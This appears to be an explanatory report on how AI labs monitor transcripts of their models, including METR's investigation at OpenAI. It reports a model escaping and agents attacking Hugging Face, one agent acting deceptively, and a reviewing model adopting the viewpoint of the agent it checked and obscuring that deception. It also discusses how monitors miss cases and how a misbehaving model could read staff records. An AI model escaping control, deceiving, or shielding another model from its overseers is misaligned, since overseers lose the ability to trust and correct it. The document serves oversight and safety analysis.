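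No lab has enough people to read all its transcripts, so labs increasingly use AI models to search and summarise them. Anthropic's policy includes a plan called "eyes on everything" for the stage when models can automate research or dramatically speed it up. The company would bring together the logs of all critical AI development work and have AI look for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or models, and training that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. If the plan works, a single reader could compare evidence from teams that never talk to each other.

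Monitoring coverage has been poor in the past. OpenAI admitted that it had never monitored the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company has since made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which increases the computing they need by about 20%. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes strengthening monitoring at all stages of training.

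Delaney and colleagues ask companies to report what share of known bad behaviour their AI monitors catch and how often they raise false alarms. Readers need both figures, as well as the number of runs covered, to judge a monitor. Suppose that 50 of a lab's 100,000 runs contain something serious, and the monitor catches 45 of them. If it also flags 1% of the harmless runs, staff will have about 1,045 runs to check, which takes about 174 hours at ten minutes each. If it flags 10%, they will have about 10,000 to check, which takes nearly 1,700 hours, and a small team could easily miss the 45 serious ones.

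The most detailed public account of using AI to read transcripts comes from METR's investigation at OpenAI. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models in six days, or roughly $300 for each transcript they had. Their AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often buried the most important findings. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. It also says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

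More worryingly, the model reading the transcripts may have the same faults as the model it is checking. METR did its analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case its account did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but wasn't confident that it would have detected them.

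Adding readers helps only if they miss different cases. If two AI models each miss 10% of serious cases and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. If they miss the same cases, the combined figure is still 10%. Similarly, three reports based on one log amount to a single piece of evidence. A lab could use another developer's model as the second reader, although models trained on similar text may well share some faults. It could also have people read a random sample of transcripts, including ones the AI considered harmless.

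AI summaries can also distort a record simply by stating a disputed claim as fact. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents with machine-written summaries. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), says that OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team, which OpenAI disputes. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view, but anyone copying the claim into another database could easily leave out both notices. An internal summary should therefore link every important claim to the original entry.

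### Who may read the records

The main argument for opening a lab's records to all staff is that nobody can predict who will recognise a connection. The arguments against it include the usual reasons for restricting access, such as protecting model weights and dangerous test results. AI adds another reason, because employees may let internal models search company documents, and a misbehaving model may then be able to read the same records as staff. Delaney and colleagues recommend considering this when deciding what to redact. They would also put details of a company's defences against insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, since a disloyal employee could use those details.

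A lab can still share the fields that connect entries while withholding the dangerous details. In the invented example, employees could find the connection with only the machine, the date, the unconfirmed cause and the names of two people to ask. Priya and Tom could then decide together who should see the rest. An intruder could learn from this index which machines cause trouble, but would find it far less useful than the full records.

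#### What outside investigators ask for

Outside investigators want much more than an index. METR wants companies to log cases of AI misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. It has already documented 44 such incidents across four companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. What METR asks for can be compared with what OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood team in July and August 2026:

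| What METR wants investigators to have | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, which OpenAI attested were unredacted, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board |
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
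| Searches of the training data | None, since how the behaviour arose in training was outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the research model after the incident, and told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They could request more data, and OpenAI agreed several times.

How a company selects transcripts can matter as much as how many it provides. OpenAI at first gave the team about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a set can show how agents attacked Hugging Face, but it can't reliably show what share of the agents on the board took part. After the team pointed out gaps in its data, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the board, whatever they did there. The team then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace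 each to its author, and estimated from the results that the transcripts covered the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other outsiders who receive a company's selection of records would benefit from a similar check.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought to 30. METR was allowed to say whether the redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions, and it reported that they had not, except where noted in the text. It also acknowledged that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings.

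The nine researchers helped the team understand the agents and the data, but not who at OpenAI had known about the earlier message board. Transcripts and training data can't show this either, because they record what models did, not how employees interpreted it. To learn why the May sighting went no further, an investigator would need OpenAI's incident entries and staff messages from those weeks, and The Decoder's account of METR's requests mentions neither.
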